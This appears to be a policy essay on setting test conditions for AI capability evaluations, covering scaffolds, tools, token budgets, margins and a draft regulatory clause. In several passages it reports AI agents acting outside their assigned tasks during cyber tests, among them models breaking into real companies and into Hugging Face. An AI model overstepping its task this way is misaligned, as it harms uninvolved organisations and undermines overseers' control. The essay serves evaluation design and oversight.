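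A fixed public scaffold is the easiest to defend in a dispute. Anyone can repeat the test, every model gets the same treatment, and a developer can't pick a poor set-up. But it will suit some models better than others, as the GAIA results show, and it will become outdated, as the NEDC did. The error would appear as a growing gap between official scores and the best scores that outsiders publish for the same models, which a regulator could track every year, as the ICCT did for fuel use.

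The best available scaffold is closest to what a determined attacker would want, but nobody can prove they have found it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, *HarnessFlow* averaged 83.6% on its three benchmarks, 2.7 points more than Claude Code, and a later search may find something better. Searching also takes skilled labour, which testers may spread unevenly. Starace notes that METR, in its study of the length of tasks AI can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less effort on the others. A poor choice of scaffold becomes apparent when a later test scores much higher with one that was already available at the time of the first test.

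The developer's own scaffold is often well matched to the model, and customers, including malicious ones, may already have it. But the developer controls it, so the public version may include permission checks that block parts of a dangerous task, or the company may keep a better version for its staff. If an independent scaffold beats the developer's official result by a wide margin, the official test understated what the model can do.

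For a threshold about misuse, the most practical approach is to run both a fixed public scaffold and the developer's own, and count the higher score. If the threshold concerns well-funded actors, the tester should also spend a stated amount of time looking for a better scaffold. Adding scaffolds can't lower the highest score, so a developer gains nothing by submitting a weak one. When results vary by chance, taking the higher score slightly overstates capability, but this bias should be small next to gaps of 10 or 20 points. The public scaffold's score can also be used to compare models.

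### Which tools

The test should give the model the tools that the chosen user would have. An office worker might have web search and a spreadsheet, while a professional hacker has a command line, network scanners and programs for taking software apart. The test is too weak if it omits a tool that the misuse actor would certainly have, and too strong for a rule about criminals if it includes one that only a state laboratory owns.

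Coding agents differ enormously in the tools they offer. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 in Claude Code, while Mini-SWE-Agent, a research scaffold of about 100 lines, offers only a command line. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's makers report results in the same range as much larger systems, though with different models and on different dates. A capable model can use a command line to write many tools for itself, so the number of tools is a poor guide to what a scaffold allows. A drafter does better to list what the scaffold lets the model do: run code, install programs, search the web, or contact other computers.

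Evaluators can detect missing tools by reading a sample of failed attempts, which takes little effort. If a model repeatedly tries to download a program and fails because it has no connection, the transcript shows that the low score partly reflects the test set-up. The Code similarly requires that evaluation teams have the engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower results.

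Internet access is the hardest tool to decide on. Most real attackers have it, and many tasks are unrealistic without it. But a connected model may find the answers to a public benchmark online, and its score would then no longer measure the capability. It may also affect computers that have nothing to do with the test. The UK AI Security Institute paused and redesigned some of its cyber tests after agents with internet access acted outside their assigned task. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American framework came only weeks after rogue agents had broken into real companies.

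Making a cyber test more realistic can make it more dangerous, whereas a realistic road test of a car carries only ordinary traffic risks. The designer of a cyber test therefore has to give up some realism. Testers can use a closed network with copies of websites, allow connections only to approved addresses, or have somebody watch the run and stop it if necessary. Each method takes away something a real attacker would have. A rule should let testers restrict a tool for safety reasons, as long as they record the restriction and treat the score as a probable underestimate. A rule that required full internet access could force testers to choose between breaking it and endangering strangers.

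### Which version of the model

Developers often have several versions of a model: the one they sell, earlier ones from training, and sometimes a "helpful-only" version without safety training. The version on sale is right for testing ordinary use, because customers encounter its refusals too. For testing dangerous capabilities, the version with the fewest refusals is usually better. A refusal counts as a failed task, so a low score might reflect refusals rather than a lack of capability. The Code requires that evaluation teams have access to the version with the fewest safety measures, and OpenAI's framework has a similar provision.

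Testing a version without the public version's safeguards could overstate the danger if those safeguards are very strong. But a rule can require their strength to be assessed separately, after the model has crossed the threshold. A tester who reports only one low score from the public version can't say whether the model lacks the ability or has it but refuses to use it, and somebody may learn to bypass those refusals. If testers have only the public version, they should at least count refusals separately from failed attempts.

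Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering. A test for misuse should use the highest setting the misuse actor could pay for, though the cost can tempt testers to skip this. Starace had planned to switch reasoning on but left it off for every model, partly because the expense varied unpredictably between companies. This was fair for comparing scaffolds, but the scores are a poor estimate of the most those models could do.

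Fine-tuning is the most expensive of these choices, and whether a rule requires it should depend on what access the misuser would have. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public, and so can a thief who steals a closed model's parameters, if the thief has the computers and the skill. Ordinary customers of a closed model can fine-tune it only if the company offers that service. When a trigger concerns open release or theft, a test without fine-tuning therefore leaves out something the misuser could do. If independent researchers fine-tune the released model on a modest budget and its scores on dangerous capabilities jump, the test conditions were wrong.

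According to Campus Technology, the American framework excludes open models and covers only proprietary ones with the most advanced cyber abilities. This exclusion is hard to justify because users can modify an open model freely. When an open and a closed model score the same on an ordinary test, the test can therefore understate the open model's capability by more.

The rule also needs to identify the exact model version, because a product may keep its name after the model behind it changes. Starace could fix most models to a particular release, but Google offered no way to do so for the preview version of Gemini. If Google updates such a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. A developer could prevent this by keeping a copy of the tested version and recording which products use it.

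### What testers write down

Readers can judge whose use a test represents only if the tester records these choices, and academic researchers often don't. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched for papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. They found 18,574 and could examine the full text of 4,766. Only 18.4% of those gave the date of the evaluation. Of 524 full texts about models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) reported whether it was on.

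The tested models were often out of date too. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the leading public model at the time of testing on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point figure depends partly on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.5 points. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, and a legislator who relied on them could easily underestimate what someone could do by misusing a current model.

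A language model extracted the data for the audit, and the search missed many relevant papers. Academic studies in applied fields may also be less thorough than tests by specialist safety institutes. But papers in leading journals also often omit test details. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a separate review of 159 medical papers in such journals, of which 50.9% gave the date of the test and 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

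Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist that journals and funders would enforce. A regulator can go further and refuse to accept a score unless the developer also files the model version, settings, scaffold code and list of tools. The code is needed because a scaffold's contents can change while its name stays the same, as happened with the coding agents between April and July 2026.

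## Setting the effort: tokens, attempts and feedback

A rule can specify the model version, scaffold and tools without specifying how long the model may work. Published tests often omit this information. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks they used. Of these sources, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 56% gave no number of attempts per task.

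### The parts of effort

The *reasoning setting* is separate from the token budget for the whole attempt. In AISI's study, a model could use at most 16,000 tokens for thinking at each step, even when it had ten million tokens in total.

A clause that sets a token budget has to specify whether reread text counts, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens of new text. Over 100 steps, the new text comes to 100,000 tokens, but the agent reads about 5 million, because it reads 1,000 at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on. A budget of 5 million tokens would therefore allow about 100 steps if reread text counts and 5,000 if only new text does. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study that gave agents 100 million tokens per task, counted reread text. According to the paper, leaving it out would shift a performance curve sideways on a logarithmic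 scale without changing its shape. That is harmless when studying the shape, but it matters a lot in a rule with a fixed token limit.

A model also needs a suitable scaffold to use a large budget, such as ten million tokens, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. For some of the models in AISI's study, that limit was 200,000 tokens, so the scaffold replaced older material with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000.

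The number of attempts means little until the rule says how to combine them. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, though its average success rate is still 10%. When AISI compared open and closed models on cyber tasks, it averaged over five attempts. The average is the right measure for a user who gets one try, while the chance of at least one success is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying without getting caught.

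A tester can also spend the same tokens on one long run or on several short ones. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared such strategies on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, keeping the best of several separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while repeatedly revising the work in response to feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, revising did better, solving 93% compared with 78% for separate attempts. Each gap amounts to only two or three tasks, but the results suggest that the best strategy may depend on the token budget.

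A time limit can constrain an agent before a token limit does. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write training tasks for another model, and part of their score depends on making the tasks suitably difficult. When the researchers raised the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes, the score of one agent, Kimi K3, rose from 0.184 to 0.541. An agent can find out how difficult a draft task is only by running the other model on it, and 45 minutes left too little time for that. The two set-ups differed in smaller ways too, so the extra time may not explain the whole increase.

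A test budget can pay for more than tokens. FrontierML, a benchmark from the company Induction Labs, gives an agent 12 hours and a budget for buying computation and data. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), a $10 budget gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 45.4. Its score rose to 52.4 when the budget was $50, and $200 brought it to 58.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained much less, rising from 25.5 with the smallest budget to 29.6 with the largest.

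### What AISI's study found

McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran all six on five benchmarks in the same ReAct scaffold. In one condition they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other they told it only that the answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

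The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each answer, a message invited the model to refine it or try something substantially different. The attempt ended early if the model kept giving the same answer.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual published budget and the study's own. Where published budgets vary, the comparison starts from the highest. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, to put the benchmarks on the same scale.

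| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
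| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks negligible mainly because its token budget grew only 1.4-fold. Per tenfold increase in tokens, its scores rise almost as much as FrontierMath's. HealthBench's scores hardly moved, even though its budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary for policymakers, suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

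The gains differ greatly between models. In the study, the average gain was 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, so a correction such as "add 12 points" would be badly wrong for many models.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting further answers raised the solve rate by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, the effect of feedback on eventual success was not statistically significant. Models can often run their own code in programming tasks, which probably makes this feedback less useful.

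A rule should allow feedback during a test where someone misusing the model would also have it. A hacker sees at once whether a password works, but someone following a model's instructions in a chemistry laboratory may need weeks and expensive materials to find out whether the instructions were right. A test that corrects the model after every answer would therefore overstate what the person in the laboratory could do.

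The best way to divide up the tokens also varied by benchmark. Splitting the full budget over ten attempts instead of one added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench. For splitting to help, the total budget had to exceed about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each short attempt ran out of tokens before making useful progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

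HealthBench showed the largest gain from splitting, 28 points, but part of it may come from grading errors. A small language model graded the answers, and its scores often differed from those of stronger graders by more than 0.2 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go both ways. That is true of an average, but when any success among ten attempts counts, errors that are too generous can raise the result, while many of the harsh ones have no effect.

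The study has other limits, most of which its researchers point out. They used a single scaffold, and a different one could change both the scores and the shapes of the curves. The task sets were small, with at most 100 tasks per benchmark and only 12 for FrontierMath, and the newer models may have seen some of the tasks in training. The methods were deliberately simple, so the results show a minimum of what extra computation can achieve. All six models have since had successors, so the exact gains will date quickly. The finding that budgets matter a great deal on some tests and hardly at all on others is much less likely to become outdated.

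### Deciding whether a curve has flattened

A score is easier to interpret if the tester knows whether it was still rising when the tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score y at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model solves 57% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 60% within 10 million. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301, g = 3 / 0.301, or about 10. If growth continued at that rate, another doubling would add 3 points, and a budget of 100 million tokens would bring the score to about 70%.

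The study treats a curve as having flattened if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. The study also includes earlier AISI results from two sets of cyber tests in which the models received feedback on success. The first set has 71 tasks in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The second is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

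The two models that levelled off on The Last Ones probably did so for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack. Evaluators therefore have to read the slope together with the score.

The cut-off of 1 is too fine for tests of this size. In a test of 100 tasks with five attempts at each, or 500 runs, one success in the second half of the budget raises the score by 0.2 points and gives a g of 0.7, which counts as flat, but a second success raises g to 1.3, which counts as rising. On FrontierMath's 12 tasks, a single late success gives a g of 5.5. Even with no late successes, a tester would need about 1,000 independent runs to be 95% confident that the true slope is below 1. A rule that uses the formula should therefore require a minimum number of runs or set a higher cut-off.

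### Why a fixed budget hides more of a newer model

Until late 2025, extra tokens often did little to improve models' results on cyber tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, many models lost track of the task or couldn't recover from a mistake, so longer runs mostly added expense. Newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

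McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Newer models solved harder tasks on all six benchmarks in the analysis, and on five they succeeded more consistently at the tasks they could solve. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. The hardest tasks usually take the most tokens, so a test with a small token budget misses much of what a new model can do that its predecessor can't.

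AISI's July post expresses the effect in *time horizons*. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an 80% chance of success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The table gives AISI's approximate figures for narrow cyber tasks.

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
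| The frontier, from the fitted trend | 2 hours | 14 hours |

A rule that applied to models with a horizon of eight hours or more would cover the frontier only at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others, because the longest task in the suite in May took an expert 12 hours. AISI also found that, for models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

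The explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the successful runs that used the fewest tokens with the time a human would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. Token use varies widely around this trend, and AISI has tested the trend only in software and cyber. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

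If a rule freezes the budget at 2.5 million tokens, the gap between the official score and what a well-funded user can achieve will therefore tend to grow with each generation, as the gap between laboratory and road did under the NEDC. It won't grow on every test. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest cyber tasks on every attempt within the same cap. The tasks had become too easy, and the cap no longer lowered the score much.

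### Options for the drafter

The simplest option is a fixed number of tokens and attempts. Anyone can repeat the test, and regulators can compare models across years. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap for this reason, though it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. The cost is predictable and often modest. At 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs averaged about $10 each and none reached $60, so five attempts at 71 tasks would come to around $3,600. But as tokens get cheaper, attackers can afford more of them, and a test with a fixed budget becomes too weak. A fixed budget works well for tracking trends, but if a danger threshold uses one, the rule needs a date by which the regulator must revise the budget.

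Basing the budget on a misuse actor's money avoids some of this ageing. For example, a rule might allow the actor $100 per attempt, which the tester would convert into tokens at current prices. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a cyber test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $100 buys about 118 million tokens from Opus and 8.4 billion from DeepSeek. A rule that set the same token limit for both would represent attackers with very different amounts to spend.

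Under a money budget, the test becomes more demanding as prices fall and the actor can afford more. Results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones, show how quickly falling costs can change a test's outcome. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The median successful run cost $429 with the older model and $168 with the newer one, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). With a limit of $200 per attempt, most of the older model's runs would have failed and most of the newer model's would have succeeded.

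The weakness of a money budget is that developers set their own prices, so a high list price would shrink the official token budget. A thief who has copied the model pays only for hardware, so a trigger for security duties should use the cost of renting the necessary chips. Nobody knows exactly what a criminal group would spend, so the drafter has to choose a figure and defend it, but police and intelligence agencies can help estimate it.

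Irregular's *cost per success* is easier to compare directly with an actor's money. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, so ten attempts at $10 each with two successes give $50. As the token budget grows, this figure falls and then rises, because more of the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators can use the lowest point to choose a budget. That is sensible for a research programme with limited funds, but the budget may be too low for a danger threshold, since an attacker determined to get into one particular network will pay more than the most economical amount.

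A rule could instead require *testing until the curve flattens*. It would contain no token number to go out of date, and falling prices would make it cheaper to follow. But it would set no upper limit on the cost of testing. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points on its cyber tasks, so each gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports no plateau on The Last Ones or a second simulated attack, and raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

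A tester can also stop too early, on a false plateau. The curve will flatten early if the scaffold summarises badly or if a time limit ends runs before they use their token budget. On a very hard task, the curve may stay at zero for millions of tokens before the first success. This option therefore needs a minimum budget as well as a maximum. AISI is trying to work out "minimum informative budgets" by checking when additional computation stops helping a model solve new tasks.

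The last option is to *report the whole curve*. This takes hardly more work than testing at the largest budget, because the tester only has to record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. Scores for all smaller budgets follow from the same runs, provided that the model didn't adjust its token use to a limit it had been given. If token prices later halve, a regulator can look up the score at twice the tokens without repeating the test, as long as the original runs went that far.

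The regulator would have to extrapolate beyond the largest budget tested. AISI is still developing methods for predicting results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, so a rule shouldn't yet rely on such predictions to clear a model. A curve also doesn't determine whether a duty applies, so the rule must say which point counts. Otherwise, a developer will cite the result at the smallest budget and a worried regulator will cite the result at the largest. For a danger threshold, the best combination is to set the largest budget by how much money the misuse actor could spend and record the curve up to that point. The decision rule would still have to be written separately.

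A rule that requires large budgets must also give testers enough time and access to use them. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours. Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks before a release, and researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Under those conditions, a tester might complete only one or two such runs, however large the budget. The rule should therefore make the developer provide a connection fast enough for the required number of runs, and the testing period should start only once that connection works.

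## Turning scores into a decision: a worked clause

Even a tester with enough time ends up with only a score and a curve, so the rule must define how to turn them into a yes or no, including which test conditions count. A drafter can prescribe a *fixed procedure* that sets every condition, as the NEDC did, or use a *general standard* such as "state of the art", which leaves the conditions to the tester's judgement. A third option is an *envelope*, which sets limits for each condition and lets the tester choose anything within them, as the real-driving test does with routes and weather.

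### Procedure, standard or envelope

| | Fixed procedure | General standard | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | High | Low, since testers read the standard differently | Good once the tester has recorded the choices |
| Realism | As good as the original choice of conditions | High with a diligent tester | High if the limits match the misuse actor |
| Ageing | Fast | Slow | Moderate, since the limits need revision |
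| Ease of exploitation | Easy, because the developer knows the exact test | Easy, through a convenient reading | Harder, because the developer must prepare for the whole range |

AISI's cyber tests show how a fixed procedure becomes outdated as models improve. Neither the cap of 2.5 million tokens nor the tasks themselves still suit current models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes the institute as saying that without the cap, success rates are so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate".

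A general standard avoids this because its meaning changes with the field. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as best at the time, so the companies under the rule help set the minimum it requires. Stelling and colleagues found a related weakness in company frameworks, several of which measure risk relative to competitors. This could let standards slip across the whole industry.

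The Code also requires reproducible results, meaning that a second team using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. A regulator can use this requirement to check a tester's work, but not to decide which of two competent testers chose the right conditions.

An envelope E settles that question if the highest score within it counts. A model m then reaches the threshold T if

s(m, c) ≥ T for at least one set of conditions c in E

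Two testers can still pick different conditions and get different scores, but neither can defend a low score from a weak set-up if the other has found a better one within the limits. The main drawback is that a developer can't know in advance exactly which test its model will face. It can reduce this uncertainty by testing the model at the demanding edge of the envelope before the official tester does.

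### A draft clause

The draft clause below assumes the lawmaker has already described a misuse actor, including the actor's money, tools and access to the model. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. A developer must apply the safeguards in Schedule 1 to a model if paragraph 4 or 5 requires it.
2. A tester independent of the developer may choose any conditions within these limits:
   - Version: refusals removed, and fine-tuned if the misuse actor could fine-tune the model.
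   - Scaffold: the public reference scaffold, the developer's best one, or any other that the actor could obtain.
   - Tools and feedback: whatever the actor would have, less any restriction needed for safety.
   - Effort: at least 50 million tokens per attempt, and at most what the actor's money would buy at current prices.
3. The score is the highest share of tasks solved under any conditions tried. The tester must try at least the reference scaffold and the developer's own.
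4. The safeguards apply if the score is 50% or more.
5. They also apply if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the score, or the projected score at the actor's full budget, is 50% or more. The projection may go no further than ten times the largest budget tested.
6. If only paragraph 5 applies, the developer may pay for more tasks or longer attempts, after which the tester recalculates. The developer may not release the model in the meantime.
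7. The tester also runs every model in the reference scaffold, with 50 million tokens, one attempt per task and no feedback. The authority publishes the result for comparison between models. Nobody may use it to show that a model is below the trigger.
8. The developer keeps the record described in Schedule 2. The result lapses after twelve months, or earlier if an event in Schedule 3 occurs.

Paragraph 7 keeps what is useful about a fixed procedure. The envelope test is a poor basis for ranking models because the tester may have found an excellent scaffold for one and a mediocre one for another. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same protocol and over the same wide range of computation, which a single 50-million-token run provides.

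### An invented example

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. The best set-up solves 43% within 25 million tokens and 46% within 50 million, at which point the tester runs out of time. The misuse actor could use 500 million. All these figures are invented.

The plain score is 46%, so paragraph 4 doesn't apply. But the curve was still rising when the test stopped. Its slope over the last doubling was

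(46 − 43) / log₁₀ 2 = 3 / 0.301 ≈ 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens

The actor's budget is ten times the tested one, so the projected score is 46 + 10 = 56%, which crosses the trigger.

The other correction allows for luck. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of all the hacking tasks that matter, another sample could have given a somewhat different score. The one-sided 95% upper bound is approximately

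46% + 1.645 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) = 46% + 8.2% ≈ 54%

If the model's true success rate were 54% or higher, a score as low as 46% would occur no more than about 5% of the time. The tester therefore can't rule out a true rate above 50%, even at 50 million tokens. This bound covers only sampling error, and using a better scaffold or adding a missing tool could raise the score further.

Each correction alone puts the model over the trigger. The draft doesn't add them together, because the upper end of the projection's error range would then be so high that almost any model would exceed 50%.

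### How far the projection can be trusted

The slope in the example depends on the three tasks that the model solved between 25 and 50 million tokens. If it had solved only one task in that range, the slope would have been 3.3 and the projection 49.3%, just under the trigger. A 95% interval for the share of tasks solved in that range runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which gives a projection from 48% to 74%.

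The steady rise reported in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* supports such a projection, but the curves on some other benchmarks flatten out, and forecasting methods are still immature. *Scaling ladders*, families of models of different sizes trained in the same way, would help researchers study forecasting, but few are public. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which forecasts the accuracy of other models in a family by testing with hints, used five families, only one of which was explicitly a scaling ladder.

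The draft therefore limits the projection to one tenfold step, uses it only to bring models under the rule, and lets the developer replace it with a measurement.

The measurement may be expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* puts a 100-million-token run at $3,000 with GPT-5.5 and $5,000 with Claude Mythos, with every token priced at the same rate. AISI's runs of that length with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cost about $85, perhaps because most of the tokens were reread text, which companies usually bill at a lower rate. In the example, only the 54 unsolved tasks need longer attempts. Running each once to 500 million tokens would cost about $23,000 at the Opus figure and $1.35 million at the Mythos figure. The lower sum is small for a frontier developer, and even the higher one is affordable when the alternative is unnecessary safeguards.

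OpenAI has extended a test for this reason before. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, its gpt-5-thinking model was near the company's "High" threshold in biology, so OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses additional computation in parallel.

### Which side of the threshold the margin goes on

A drafter who copied the safety margin from car rules would move the capability trigger in the wrong direction. The conformity factor raises the emissions limit so that compliant cars don't fail when instruments read too high. Multiplying a 50% capability trigger by the early factor of 1.43 would raise it to 71.5%, and the rule would then not apply to a model that scored 70% in a weak test.

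The main error in a capability test is a score that is too low, which can happen when the tester stops early or picks a poor scaffold. The margin has to make up for this. If the danger begins at a true capability of T, the duties should begin at a measured score of T − m, where m is the margin. In the example, the upper bound works like a margin of about eight points, since the duties apply to any model that solves 42 or more of the 100 tasks.

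The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a margin but does not specify its size. Signatories must consider three sources of uncertainty: changes in the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment; errors in the assessment; and safeguards that might fail. For errors in the assessment, the Code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A regulator could measure this by comparing each model's official score with the best score anyone obtained from it over the following year, then set the margin m large enough to have covered 95% of the differences. Until enough of these comparisons exist, a margin calculated from each test's slope and number of tasks is easier to defend than a round number.

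OpenAI applies a margin but doesn't put a number on it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the Californian and EU rules, reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and requires safeguards even during development. The announcement shows that a developer will sometimes apply a margin against its own commercial interest. But outsiders can't check a claim like "cannot rule out" unless the company specifies how much doubt is too much, as a 95% bound does.

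### Harmless models inside the margin

One objection to a margin is that it catches models that are not dangerous. The table shows how often this would happen if each task were an independent draw. It compares a dangerous model, whose true success rate is exactly 50%, with a harmless one at 40%.

| Rule | Dangerous model escapes | Harmless model caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score, 100 tasks | 46% | 3% |
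| Upper bound, 100 tasks | 4% | 38% |
| Upper bound, 500 tasks | 5% | Under 1% |

With 100 tasks the objection is fair, because the upper bound flags more than a third of such harmless models. With 500 tasks the upper bound flags few of them, and it still rarely misses dangerous models. The developer can shrink the margin by using a better test, whereas under the plain score it has no reason to want one. Finding 500 good tasks is hard, because difficult and realistic ones take experts a long time to write. Repeating the same 100 tasks five times helps less, because it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative selection.

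A rule can also reduce the burden on developers whose models score inside the margin. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two stages of testing. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and a model that crosses one may go on to a "deep dive", such as expert attempts at misuse or a laboratory study. Paragraph 6 of the draft similarly offers a larger test before the safeguards begin. The developer still loses time, and a month or two matters a lot in this industry. That delay is reasonable when the danger is a catastrophe, but for a duty such as publishing a reliability figure, the plain score is enough.

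### What to record

The Code already requires signatories to report all relevant results, how they elicited the model and how they scored it, and to keep detailed descriptions for at least ten years after release. They must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more on request. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would include a spoiled run only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for 30 samples.

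To repeat a test, another team would need:

- the exact model version, any fine-tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions) and the reasoning setting
- the scaffold's code, including how it summarises old text
- the tools, the network access and any restrictions for safety
- the token, time and money limits, the prices used, and whether reread text counts
- the number of attempts, how the tester combined them, and the feedback after each answer
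- the tasks and the scoring program, including the version of any model that graded answers
- the result of every run, the tokens used at its first success, and how it ended
- every set-up that the tester tried and abandoned
- full transcripts, kept securely if they contain dangerous material

How each run ended shows whether the token budget limited the model's performance. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, 34% of attempts on TerminalBench ended because the tokens ran out. None did on HealthBench, because the models had started to repeat their answers. A low score on TerminalBench is therefore a reason to extend the test, while more tokens would probably have changed little on HealthBench.

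### When to test again

OpenAI states that one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of these tests is to set an upper bound. The objection is sound, since a lower bound alone can never show that a model is safe to release. Adding a margin to the score gives a provisional upper bound, which is valid only while its assumptions hold. A rule must therefore list the events that reopen the result.

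Retesting every model after each improvement would be wasteful, so a rule could require a new test only when somebody shows that a new scaffold raises scores on similar tasks by more than the model's distance from the trigger. If the trigger is 50%, a model at 46% would need a new test after a gain of more than four points, and a model at 20% after a gain of more than thirty.

*Fine-tuning access.* OpenAI reassesses a model if enabling fine-tuning or releasing the parameters means the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. The case for reassessment is strong. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes how an adversary can improve a hacking agent for about $36, using eight hours of computation on a single advanced chip.

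When token prices fall, a new test is needed only if the recorded curve ends below the budget the actor can now afford.

Axios reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a model scores low on a hacking test and then does something like this, that field evidence shows the test was wrong.

The Code covers most of these events. Signatories must update their report on a model if further training, new tools or more computation materially change its capabilities, if a serious incident occurs, or if evaluation methods materially improve. They must finish the new assessment before releasing a deliberate change, but otherwise have "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. For their most capable models, they must also send an updated report every six months, with some exceptions.

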